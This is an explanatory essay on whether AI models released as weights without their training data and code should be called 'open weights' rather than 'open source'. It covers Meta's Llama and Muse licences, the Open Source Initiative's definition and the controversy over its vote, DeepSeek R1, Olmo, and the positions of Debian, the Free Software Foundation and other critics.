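# Should "open weights" be a separate category from "open source AI"?

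## What developers release with a model, and how Llama started the dispute

"Open source AI" is a label for AI models that anyone may use, study, change and share. Companies and researchers roughly agree on that definition, but they disagree on what a developer has to release for a model to qualify. Most models that the public can download come as a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output, without the data and programs used to produce them. Some people call such a release open source, while others call it "open weights" and want to reserve "open source" for models that also come with the data and programs. The choice of term has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties.

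### The parts of a release

A developer starts with a very large amount of training data, such as text or images. Training code filters the data, runs it through the model in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The architecture defines the model's calculation, including how many layers there are, how they connect and where each weight goes. Training produces a file of weights, and the developer needs a separate program, the inference code, to turn a user's input into an output.

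The developer can publish any of these and keep back the rest. With only the architecture, other people can train a model of the same design, but they can't run the original. With the weights, architecture and inference code, they can run the original model on their own machines without sending anyone their data. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that has 816 billion weights and fits on two Apple desktop computers.

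A recipient with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. It also warns that fine-tuning can remove a developer's safeguards, and that developers cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

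Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and which settings governed the training, and a recipient can run it on other data. The training data lets a recipient check whether the model learned from a particular novel, somebody's private correspondence, or the questions of a well-known test. If the test questions were included, a high score on that test means little. With data and code together, a recipient can train the model again with something changed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of open-weight models for a Brussels think tank, that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without them. Even with them, few could afford to reproduce a leading model, since developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars by Bengio and colleagues' estimate.

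### The four freedoms and the preferred form

Programmers had this argument about ordinary software decades ago. The Free Software Foundation, which Richard Stallman started in 1985, lists four freedoms users should have: to run a program for any purpose, to study how it works and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. People debating AI usually shorten these to "use, study, modify and share". The foundation adds that nobody can really study or change a program without its source code.

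The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, a ten-point checklist built on much the same idea. Point 2 requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Points 5 and 6 rule out licences that discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour.

A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which people mostly cannot. Without the phrase about the preferred form, a company could claim to be open while publishing only the machine code, or source code with every meaningful name scrambled. The phrase rules out both, because the company's own programmers would not use either to fix a bug.

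This test gives two answers for a model. Training looks a lot like compiling, since it turns data and code into an unreadable file of numbers. On that view, the source is the data and the training code. But people who want to change a finished model hardly ever retrain it from scratch. They fine-tune the weights, and so do the original developer's staff, whereas no software company routinely improves its product by editing machine code. On that view, the weights might be the preferred form.

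The materials a developer needs seem to depend on the change they want to make. A developer who wants a politer chatbot can fine-tune the model. One who wants a model that never learned some dangerous piece of chemistry is better off with the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples before training blocked malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) of October 2024 requires the training code and a detailed description of the data, but not data that the developer cannot share. The dispute over Llama began more than a year earlier, over a simpler issue.

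### Llama

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it. In July it released Llama 2, with weights that businesses could download and use, and presented it as open source. Mark Zuckerberg said in the announcement that open source "drives innovation because it enables many more developers to build". Fortune (2023) reported the announcement alongside a little-noticed clause in the licence.

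Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company whose products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users" in the month before the release to request a separate licence, which Meta could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". The requirement did not apply to companies that passed that threshold later. The licence also barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output "to improve any other large language model", and it required users to follow an acceptable use policy that listed forbidden purposes.

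The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected within the month. Its *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* said that Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions", and that the limit on commercial use failed point 5 of the Open Source Definition and the use policy failed point 6. The OSI argues against restricting fields of use because nobody knows in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel came to be used in medical devices and aeroplanes because its licence didn't prevent it, while Meta's policy excluded work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances, some of which might do a lot of good. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, agreed with the OSI, though The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* also quotes its praise for Meta's most permissive licence yet.

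The OSI did not bring up Llama's training data at all.

Meta kept calling Llama open source but changed the licence terms. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models and instead asked developers to start those models' names with "Llama". It kept the 700 million threshold, which also appears in its licence for Llama 3.2 and in the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* from 2025.

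By then Llama also had a regional limit. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to any multimodal model (one that handles both images and text, for example) from people who live in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. They may still use products that others have built on the model, and Meta says an EU resident who works for a company based elsewhere may use the model for that job. Both models in the original Llama 4 release were multimodal, so the exclusion covered the whole release.

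When the OSI published the OSAID, Meta's spokesperson Faith Eischen told The Verge that the company disagreed with it. She said that there was no single definition of open source AI, and that earlier definitions of open source did not capture the complexity of current models. That fairly describes the difficulty with source code and training data, but it does not apply to the licence, because a user threshold is as easy to recognise in a model's licence as in a word processor's.

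Meta also defended its restrictions on safety grounds. Safety could justify parts of the use policy, but hardly the 700 million threshold, and even the use policy may not achieve much. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Llama models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence terms explicitly prohibited.

The OSI returned to the subject after publishing the OSAID, and in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* it accused Meta of open-washing, which means calling a product open while withholding or restricting important parts of it. The OSI saw "no need to bring up" its new definition, since the Llama 3 licences already failed freedom 0 and points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition. It slightly overstated its case by writing that Meta had excluded everyone in the European Union from "the model", when the exclusion applied only to multimodal models.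 The rest of the complaint follows directly from the text of the licences, and Meta's only plausible reply seems to be that the Open Source Definition should not govern models.

Meta gradually changed how it described its models in 2026. Its first model of the year, Muse Spark, was proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg promising that "new open source models" would join the same family. In August, Fortune (2026) was still describing a Zuckerberg essay that presented Meta's commitment to open source as the way to challenge Chinese developers. But Meta's developer site introduced that month's release, Muse Glimmer, as "an open-weight model", and it had a standard licence, Apache 2.0, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*.

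Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It again calls the model "open-weight", and its announcement uses "open-source" only for someone else's program, on which Meta had tested the model. Lambert (2026), who follows open models in the newsletter Interconnects, reviews the terms of Meta's own licence in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products must display "Built with Muse", and companies that make more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence to deploy the model. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy, which in Lambert's view makes the model "extremely not open-source". All of these terms extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. For its largest downloadable model, Meta has therefore dropped the "open-source" label that its critics objected to, but kept the kind of terms they objected to. Lambert expects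 many users to ignore those terms, and thinks licences have not so far decided which models people adopt.

### A restrictive licence is one fault, missing data and code another

People who say that Llama "isn't really open source" may be objecting to its restrictive licence or to the lack of published data and training code. A company can replace a restrictive licence with a standard one, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. Publishing the data and training code is harder, and Özcan and colleagues allow that a developer may have legitimate reasons to withhold them, such as privacy or a competitive advantage.

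Llama 4 comes with the restrictions above, and Meta describes its training data only in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* reproduces Meta's description, which lists publicly available data, licensed data and material from Meta's own services, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. That is not enough detail for a reader to reassemble the data. Bengio and colleagues note that Llama models come with inference code but no training code.

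DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has only the second fault. Its weights carry the MIT licence, a standard open source licence, and anyone may use them for any purpose, including training a competing model. DeepSeek described its method in a paper but published neither the training data nor the training code. When engineers at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, set out that same month to reproduce R1, they had to build substitutes for both.

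Olmo has neither fault. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 as a fully open model, with weights, training code and data. The data include a corpus of about 9.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that anyone can download and search. The weights and code are released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

| | Llama 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
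| Weights and inference code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | General description | No | Yes |
| Licence limits who may use it, or for what | Yes | No | No |

Both of the OSI's statements about Llama concern the bottom row. They would still apply if Meta published all its training data, and they have no bearing on DeepSeek R1. Llama is therefore a poor test of whether "open weights" should be a separate category. R1 is a much better test, because nobody can object to its licence and the only remaining dispute is about what DeepSeek didn't release.

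### How "open weights" spread

The new term let people talk about all these releases without first settling that argument. The US government needed such a term by October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI called for a study of powerful models with "widely available" weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, carried out the study. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, covers models with widely available weights, whether or not the developer has also published the data or chosen an approved licence. This makes sense for a study of risk, because a stranger who wants to remove a model's safeguards needs the weights but not the data or an approved licence. The NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the release of weights for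 the time being. It called the models "open-weight" when it announced the report.

Bengio and colleagues also use the term for any model whose weights are publicly available, so their table of release options puts Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 in the same row despite their different licences. They add that most models called open source are "more accurately described as 'open-weight'", because developers hold back training code and data, and because open source software usually has a permissive licence, which Llama lacks. Özcan and colleagues are a little stricter, and reserve "open-weight" for models that people can also freely modify and fine-tune.

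The NTIA and Bengio and colleagues both use "open weights" as the wider term, which includes open source models. An open-weight model can be open source but isn't necessarily, as a heading in the 2026 safety report says in nearly the same words. By this definition, Olmo and Llama are both open-weight models. People who want "open weights" to be a separate category for models released without their data are asking for a narrower meaning than either document gives the term.

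## The Open Source Initiative's definition and its reasons for not requiring all the data

DeepSeek R1 is not open source under the OSI's definition, despite its permissive licence, because its release lacks the required training code and description of the data. A hospital that provided both could have its model qualify while keeping its patient records private.

### What a developer has to release

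The Open Source Initiative starts from the four freedoms and adds that exercising them requires access to the preferred form for modification. For a machine-learning system, that form consists of data information, code and parameters.

Data information must be detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all their training data, including any they cannot share: where it came from, what it covers, and how they selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. They must also list all training data that is publicly available or that third parties can supply, free or for a fee, and say where to get it.

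The code has to be complete, from the programs that filtered the data to those that run the finished model, and it needs an OSI-approved licence. The OSI has never required this much for ordinary software, where people may write open source programs with a proprietary compiler. It explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that compilers follow common standards, while training code does not.

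The parameters are the weights and similar settings. The OSI requires "OSI-approved terms" for them instead of a licence, because it is still unclear whether copyright covers weights. These terms must still allow use for any purpose, so Llama's licence fails here too. The terms may require people who share a modified version to do so under the same terms.

The OSI applies the same test to the parts of a system. Developers may speak of "Open Source weights" only if they also release the data information and the code that produced those weights. On its page about open weights, the OSI uses that term for weights that carry an OSI-approved licence, such as the MIT licence, but come without the training code and data. This usage is narrower than the NTIA's and excludes Llama.

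The OSI already treats open weights as a separate category, as its critics want. The OSI and its critics disagree about whether a model counts as open source AI if it comes with all its code and a thorough description of its data, but not the data.

### Four classes of data

The OSI sorts training data by what the law lets a developer do with them, and asks for something different in each case.

| Class | What outsiders can do with the data | What the developer must provide |
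|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, change and pass them on | The data |
| Public | Inspect them while they remain available | Full details of where to find them |
| Obtainable | Get them, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get them |
| Unshareable | Nothing, for a reason the developer can explain, such as privacy | A detailed description |

The hospital belongs in the last row. It has to describe its patient records in enough detail that another hospital could create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The second hospital could then run the published code and get a comparable model. It could learn that the first hospital's records were full of errors only if the description disclosed this.

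The second row has a more ordinary weakness, which the OSI acknowledges. When web pages disappear, a list of links no longer leads to the data.

The text of the definition is looser than the table. It calls for descriptions and lists but doesn't require developers to release any dataset, even an open one. That requirement comes from the OSI's answers to questions. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) repeats it, and allows a description instead of the complete data only "when distribution isn't possible". But the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lets developers choose between releasing the data and releasing a detailed account of how they built them. These documents therefore differ on whether a company that could publish its data may choose not to.

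### The vote and the trial run

The OSI began work on the question in 2022 and first proposed to finish in 2025. The OSI says the organisations it consulted thought that was too slow, partly because European regulators might write their own definition first. The board set a deadline of October 2024. It also wanted the definition to come with examples of existing systems that met it, which ruled out a standard that no system could yet meet.

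In February 2024, four workgroups, with 32 listed members in total, each examined one of four systems: the language models BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia, and the computer vision project OpenCV. For each component on a list, the members voted on whether people needed it to use, study, modify and share the system. The OSI added up the votes and sorted the components into bands. It rated model parameters, architecture, inference code and training code as "required", and the code for preparing data as "likely required". Training datasets were one band lower, at "maybe required", alongside usage documentation and the research paper.

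The OSI then drew its line just above the training datasets, so the definition would not require them. It later described this line as arbitrary, a hypothesis to test in the next stage. The test was whether a definition without the datasets would admit models that were clearly not open source, such as Llama.

Sam Johnston, a critic of the draft, went through the spreadsheets and reported in *We heard you*, a 2024 thread on the OSI's forum, that only members of the Llama 2 group had been able to vote minus one. When the OSI added the groups together, each minus one cancelled a vote from another group. Two Meta employees sat in the Llama 2 group, and Johnston found that one of them, a lawyer, had voted against requiring data every time. But the member who cancelled the most votes across all components was Stefano Zacchiroli of the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, with 49. Zacchiroli had consistently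 held that people need the training datasets to study and modify a model, and Johnston recounts later in the thread that he was shocked to learn of the effect.

The reply on the OSI's behalf in *We heard you* conceded that the minus-one votes should have counted as zero. It explained that the organisers had dropped that option after the Llama 2 group because it complicated the voting. The OSI later wrote that it had recounted without those votes and got the same results.

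Johnston also objected to the cut-off. Without the minus-ones, he counted 28 votes for training datasets and 42 for the parameters. He then used a clustering algorithm to group components with similar totals. With two groups, the datasets fell among the required components. With three, they fell in the middle, roughly where the OSI had put them. Johnston preferred two groups because a component is either required or it isn't. That is a reasonable argument, but the vote totals alone don't show whether two groups or three is the right choice.

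In his count, code got more votes than the datasets, but only when two entries are combined. "Training, validation and testing code", which the OSI made compulsory, got 25 votes, fewer than the datasets. Another 13 went to "training code", which apparently has a separate entry because the groups' lists differed.

This vote probably could not have decided much either way. Thirty-two people voting on four freedoms could have cast 128 votes for each component, but the parameters got only a third of that, even though a model cannot run without them. The votes for data are more informative when split by freedom. Another participant in *We heard you* counted 13 people who considered the datasets necessary for studying a system, which was nearly half of all the votes Johnston had found for the datasets.

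The trial run came in May 2024, when volunteers set out to check drafts of the definition against 13 systems whose developers described them as open. Most could not finish, because they could not find the documentation. The OSI nevertheless published a list:

- **Passed:** Pythia, OLMo, T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder
- **Would probably pass with a different licence:** BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon
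- **Failed:** Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral

The OSI had hoped for this result, since Llama had failed even though the definition did not require the datasets. But none of the five models that passed depended on patient records or other private data, so nobody had to decide the harder question of whether a description could replace data that outsiders would never see.

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) differing assessments of Falcon suggest that it might be difficult to judge whether a skilled person could rebuild a model. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about an earlier draft of the definition, Falcon fails for lack of data information and would fail under any licence. In the final list, only its licence prevents it from qualifying. The OSI has since decided to keep approving licences but not to certify individual systems, so developers have to make that judgment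 about their own models.

### The case against requiring the data

The OSI's first reason for not requiring all the training data is that it does not consider them a model's source code. People wrote the Linux kernel's source code, and anyone can read it and reliably rebuild the same program from it. A language model instead acquires its abilities through training, and even its creators have trouble repeating a training run exactly. Practitioners who want to change a trained model also do not necessarily go back to the original dataset.

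This last point threatens the OSI's own position, because if the weights are the preferred form, it is hard to justify requiring the training code and a description of the data. The OSI answers that outsiders should be able to fork a system, meaning to take it in a new direction with the same information the original developers had. For example, they could drop the private data and train a new model on the rest. To do that, they would need the code and a good description of the data, but not the private data itself.

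The legal argument for not requiring all the data is stronger. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, wrote in All Things Open's *For the good of us all* that the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to publication. Italy claims rights over images of Michelangelo's David, and what counts as public domain varies by country. A developer who may lawfully use a collection therefore cannot always guarantee that others may use it too.

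The hosts of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement, although it appears to be legal to share in Japan. The OSI asks whether, if open source AI required a public dataset, Pythia would be open source only in Japan, whether it would have stopped being open source when the Pile went offline, and what that would mean for applications already built on it. Some training methods also never produce a dataset to publish. In federated learning, for instance, the data stay on many separate machines and only updates to the model leave them.

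The OSI also points out that a data requirement would hurt honest developers most. It suspects that proprietary companies trained on much the same material as the Pile, but this is hard to prove because they don't publish their data, so the developers who get sued are the ones who do publish.

These are good reasons for a developer to withhold data, but weaker reasons for calling the resulting model open source. Maffulli warned that a data requirement could force developers to break copyright law, but a definition only decides who may use a name, and a developer who cannot publish the data could still release the model as open weights. He also compared data information with an exception in the GNU General Public License, a free software licence, that lets distributors leave out components that normally come with the operating system. That exception covers software that recipients already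 have, but people who receive a hospital's model do not have its records.

The OSI's remaining argument is practical: requiring all the data would limit the term "open source AI" to models trained only on open data. The OSI expects that niche to be "tiny", even compared with open source's share of ordinary software. Maffulli added that such models would always have to use smaller datasets, and that open source medical AI trained on private data could not exist.

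### How small is the niche?

The prediction about smaller datasets can be partly checked. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, roughly ten times the size of the original Pile. They used it to train two models with seven billion weights each, on one trillion and two trillion tokens. They reported that the models performed about as well as same-size models from the first two generations of Llama, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing.

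So developers can train a useful general model on open data, and "tiny" was too pessimistic. But Llama 2 was almost two years old by then, and the corpus that Ai2 released with Olmo 3 a few months later was far larger. Developers who limit themselves to open licences do have less text, as Maffulli predicted. Two models of this size don't show whether those developers could train a very large model on that text.

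Olmo shows that a developer can publish its training data, but doing so may carry legal risk. The OSI noted in 2024 that Dolma, the dataset behind the earlier OLMo models, seemed to have the same legal problems as the Pile, and that nobody had sued Ai2 "yet". An open licence on a collection does not settle the rights in every text it contains. The Common Pile is meant to avoid that problem by selecting texts according to their own licences. Neither project answers the OSI's argument about medical records.

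The law may not be the main reason developers withhold data, either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the maker of the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the detailed description of training data that the OSI asks for. Those developers could have published a description without publishing any copyrighted material. In an earlier post, Mozilla blamed competitive pressure as well as legal risk, and noted that sharing datasets was once common. A detailed description shows competitors how to assemble similar data, and it shows copyright holders which developers to sue.

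This considerably weakens the argument that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a niche. The OSI relaxed the requirement to avoid that outcome, but none of the best-known releases qualifies as open source AI anyway. There are exceptions among other models, such as one Mozilla mentions from Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. But a developer willing to release all of that would also pass the critics' stricter test. The relaxed rule makes a difference only for developers who would publish everything except the data they cannot share, and so far it is hard to point to many of them.

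### The OSI's position in 2026

Licences have become less of an obstacle. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had an OSI-approved licence. It adds that the licence does not make them open source AI, because people need access to more than the weights to use, study, share and modify a system.

That claim goes too far for use and sharing, as DeepSeek R1's licence shows. In September the Open Source Initiative said more carefully that open weights let people exercise "some freedoms, but not all, and only to a certain degree". Without the code and either the data or information about it, people cannot fully study such a model and can modify it only within limits.

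To show what open source adds, the OSI described an experiment on Olmo in which researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. They relied on the full training dataset and on checkpoints, copies of the model Ai2 saved during training. The definition lists checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include, and it does not require the full dataset when the developer cannot share it. The OSI's best illustration of the freedom to study is therefore a model that exceeds the OSI's requirements.

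In 2024 the OSI planned for a committee to suggest changes to the definition every quarter, and a year later it promised to develop the text as technology and practice matured. In autumn 2026, under a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people from industry, government and universities to discuss the definition's future at small meetings in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. Vidal (2026), in *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026*, said the Raleigh meeting, which the OSI organised with Duke University, was meant to help people apply the definition and to give the OSI a research agenda. Neither announcement proposed a specific change to the definition, including its rule on training data. On 10 November, when the OSI reported on the first salon, its website still listed version 1.0 as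 the definition.

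## The case that training data is the source and weights alone need another name

Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition and co-founded the OSI, told Cassel for *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that the original definition still works for AI if people treat a model's training data as its source code. He thinks the OSI should have published a procedure for applying it instead of writing a separate definition for AI. A model without its training data would then fail point 2, which requires source code, and nobody would have to judge whether a description of the data was good enough.

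### Weights as a compiled program

Proponents of this view compare training a model to compiling a program. A compiled program given away without its source code is freeware, which people may use and share but can't properly study or change. By the same reasoning, weights released without the training data and code are also freeware, however permissive their licence.

People on the OSI's forum extended the comparison while the definition was being drafted. In a thread on draft 0.0.9, one person imagined that every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, an open source database program, had vanished. Anyone with the source code could build it again immediately, but nobody could rebuild a model without its code and data. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, another person described a software project that nobody would call open source, because it keeps two of its libraries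 proprietary, even though it documents them very well.

The PostgreSQL example makes retraining sound easier than it is, since a second training run is expensive and, as the OSI points out, hard to repeat exactly. The example of the two libraries is harder for the OSI to answer, because data information also documents something the developer withholds.

Perens admits that some systems keep learning while people use them, so their source keeps growing. In 2024 he said the old definition could still handle such systems. A year later he told FOSS Force that memory was the main problem, because if an AI remembers a conversation, its user has become an open source contributor, and many users would rather keep their chats private. This seems to stretch the analogy too far, since saved chats are more like documents written in a word processor than like its source code, unless somebody trains the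 model on them.

Sam Johnston, who had gone through the OSI's voting spreadsheets, applied the argument to Whisper, the OpenAI speech recognition model he had used to transcribe the OSI's 18 online meetings about the definition. In *The Missing Third Leg*, a forum post from shortly before the OSI finished its definition, he listed what OpenAI had released: code and weights under the MIT licence, along with documentation and a worked example. In place of the training data, he found a list of links to other people's datasets and one file of subtitles for a few dozen clips from a late-night television show. He could use and share Whisper as he liked, but he wrote that attempts to study or modify it, beyond very limited fine-tuning, had led to "no end of confusion and dead ends".

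Mo Zhou, a developer of Debian, a major free operating system built by volunteers, replied with an example from research. Suppose someone thinks of a better way to train Whisper, trains a new model on their own recordings, and gets better results than OpenAI did. They can't tell whether the method or the recordings caused the improvement. With OpenAI's data, they could first reproduce the published results and then change only the method.

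Zhou's example supports requiring the training code at least as much as requiring the data. A researcher with the complete code could train two models on the same new recordings, one with each method, and compare them. The researcher would still need the original data to check OpenAI's own results or to trace one of Whisper's mistakes to the recordings that caused it.

Whisper fails the OSI's test as well as Johnston's, because the finished definition requires the code that prepared the data and, by Johnston's own account, OpenAI had held that code back. He had taken Whisper for a borderline case and called it exactly the kind of system the OSI wanted to certify.

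### The Open Weight Definition

Johnston first suggested lesser labels for these models, such as "Open Source AI Lite", but by January 2025 he preferred a name without "open source" in it. He was by then convenor of the Open Source Alliance, which presented a draft standard in Paris that month and announced it in *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025).

Heather Meeker, a technology licensing lawyer, had started a similar project with the investment firm OSS Capital in June 2023. Meeker (2023), in *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, left aside the question of rights in training data and expected the hardest part to be deciding what a developer must disclose. The Alliance's answer was the weights and nothing else. Its draft follows the ten points of the Open Source Definition, and Belshaw, in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, reproduces the full text. In short:

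1. Anyone may sell or give away the weights as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty.
2. The developer must supply the weights in the form that practitioners actually use. Scrambled weights and unfinished checkpoints do not count, and compressed versions count only with a clear label.
3. People may modify the weights and share the result under the same terms.
4. The licence must explicitly let people distribute modified weights, but may require a new name or version number.
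5. The licence may not discriminate against persons or groups.
6. It may not restrict fields of use, such as business or genetic research.
7. Everyone who receives a copy has the same rights, without needing a further licence.
8. Those rights may not depend on the weights being part of a particular product.
9. The licence may not restrict other components that people distribute alongside the weights.
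10. It may not depend on a particular technology or style of interface.

The draft's biggest change to the Open Source Definition is in point 2. The original requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify a program, while the draft requires the form in which a practitioner would use the weights. None of the ten points mentions training code, inference code or a description of the data. DeepSeek R1 passes because of its MIT licence, while Llama fails points 5 and 6, as it does under the original definition.

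According to the Alliance, the draft protects the freedoms to use and share a model, but not necessarily those to study and modify it. People can still fine-tune the model and observe how it responds to different inputs, but they can't fully remove the influence of data it was trained on or retrain it with a different architecture. The Alliance considers this an acceptable compromise for many applications.

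The ten points do not separate open-weight models from open source ones. *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025), the Alliance's second announcement, describes them as a baseline that developers may exceed, so Olmo 3 meets them too. The draft's online repository, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, separates the two by advising the use of "Open Weight" instead of "Open Source" when the training data are "not available or appropriately licensed". The hospital in the OSI's example would have to use the lesser name, even if it published all its code and a thorough description of its records.

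The Alliance planned to present a final version at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but the repository still labels the text "Draft v0.1" and lists no organisations that have adopted it. The term has spread without the definition. For instance, Meta calls Muse Spark Open "open-weight", although the model doesn't meet the draft definition because larger companies need a separate licence to deploy it.

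### Brock, the Free Software Foundation and Kühn

Amanda Brock, who runs the non-profit OpenUK and once sat on the OSI's board, welcomed the draft as a step towards something else. In *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (2025), she told Bridgwater that defining open source AI as a whole was the wrong approach. She would define openness separately for each component, such as the data, the weights and the software. She later told FOSS Force that people should keep using existing definitions for what they were written to cover, and add a new one only where there is a gap. OpenUK now avoids the term "open source AI" wherever it can.

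Brock also rejects the OSI's legal argument. If privacy law stops a hospital from publishing its records, she would say that the records aren't open, and that the reason for withholding them doesn't affect what "open" means. Judging each component separately describes the hospital's release more precisely than a single label could. But an official deciding whether a model qualifies for a legal exemption needs a yes or no, and a list of components can't provide one until somebody decides which ones must be open.

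The Free Software Foundation would classify a machine learning system as either free or nonfree. In October 2024 it announced that its future criteria would require the software, the raw training data and the associated scripts to grant users the four freedoms. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. Cassel reports that the foundation would still call the resulting system nonfree, but says using it "could be ethically excusable" if it did a specialised job vital for society, such as diagnosing disease.

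The OSI relaxed its data requirement partly so that open source medical AI could exist. The foundation's position is probably the best answer to that example, because it allows hospitals to build and use the same models without anyone changing the meaning of "free".

The foundation is stricter about data than Johnston, who thinks insisting on open data licences would rule out too much. He only wants the data to be accessible to anyone who builds the model. He also accepts the consequence that the OSI raised about Pythia. In *The Missing Third Leg*, he writes that a model should immediately stop qualifying if its data go offline, just as a version of Linux would if the server with its source code went down. Olmo 3 therefore meets Johnston's standard as long as Ai2's corpus stays available. It may not meet the foundation's, because the open licence on the corpus doesn't settle the rights in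 every text.

In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, calls public, freely licensed training sets the ideal and the preferred form for modification. But he doesn't yet know whether they are the only way to respect users' rights, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

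Kühn's main complaint is that the OSI acted too early. The Open Source Definition came at least twelve years after companies had widely adopted free software, but when the OSI defined open source AI in 2024, it had only a small sample of language models to examine. He asked the OSI to reissue the AI definition as recommendations and announced he would run for its board to get the definition repealed.

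### Debian

Debian's position matters because the Open Source Definition grew out of the Debian Free Software Guidelines and Debian has to decide what to distribute. Zhou drafted an unofficial machine learning policy for the project about six years before the OSI finished its definition. He coined the name "ToxicCandy" for models released under an open source licence while their developers hide the training data. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, he warned Debian that the OSI was about to accept such models, and asked whether the project should vote on its own position.

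Zhou gave the example of a model that starts to deliver advertisements. With ordinary software, a programmer can delete the code for a pop-up ad and recompile the program. With a ToxicCandy model, he argued, only the original developer can find the cause and fix it. He is right about finding the cause, but outsiders who can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning could probably remove the advertisements the same way. They would have more trouble showing that no similar behavior remained.

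Debian nearly held a vote on this question after Zhou proposed its *General Resolution* (2025) on AI models in April 2025, with eight seconders. The resolution would have declared that models released without their original training data or training program do not comply with the guidelines, and kept them out of "main", the core section of Debian's archive. It left open whether the "non-free" section could carry them. An appendix conceded that volunteers could write a program like Emacs by themselves in the early days of free software but can't easily train a large model, so people might define free AI without being able to make a useful example of it.

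The proposal left some practical questions open. A reader, geofft (2025), commenting on the LWN.net article *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, asked whether the training data had to be in Debian's own archive or just publicly available somewhere. If they had to be in "main", they would need a free licence, which would exclude models trained on text that anyone can read but not everyone may redistribute. geofft also asked what would happen to a model whose training program needs CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, when the finished model doesn't.

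Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to vote on it. In February 2026, *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), by the writer of a counter-proposal, offered it again. Debian's developers voted on AI that August, but the *General Resolution* (2026) on language models concerned whether contributors may use AI tools, and the winning option neither endorses nor prohibits them. Debian has therefore not settled the status of models released without their training data, and Johnston was premature when he told Cassel in 2024 that the project had rejected the OSI's definition.

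### What outsiders can do with the data

In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, lists things that nobody outside the company that trained a model can do with its weights alone. In his examples, a developer who suspects that the model would be safer without text from Reddit can't remove that text and retrain the model. A regulator can't search the training data for instructions about bioweapons, and a scientist can't tell how much of the model's output repeats its training text.

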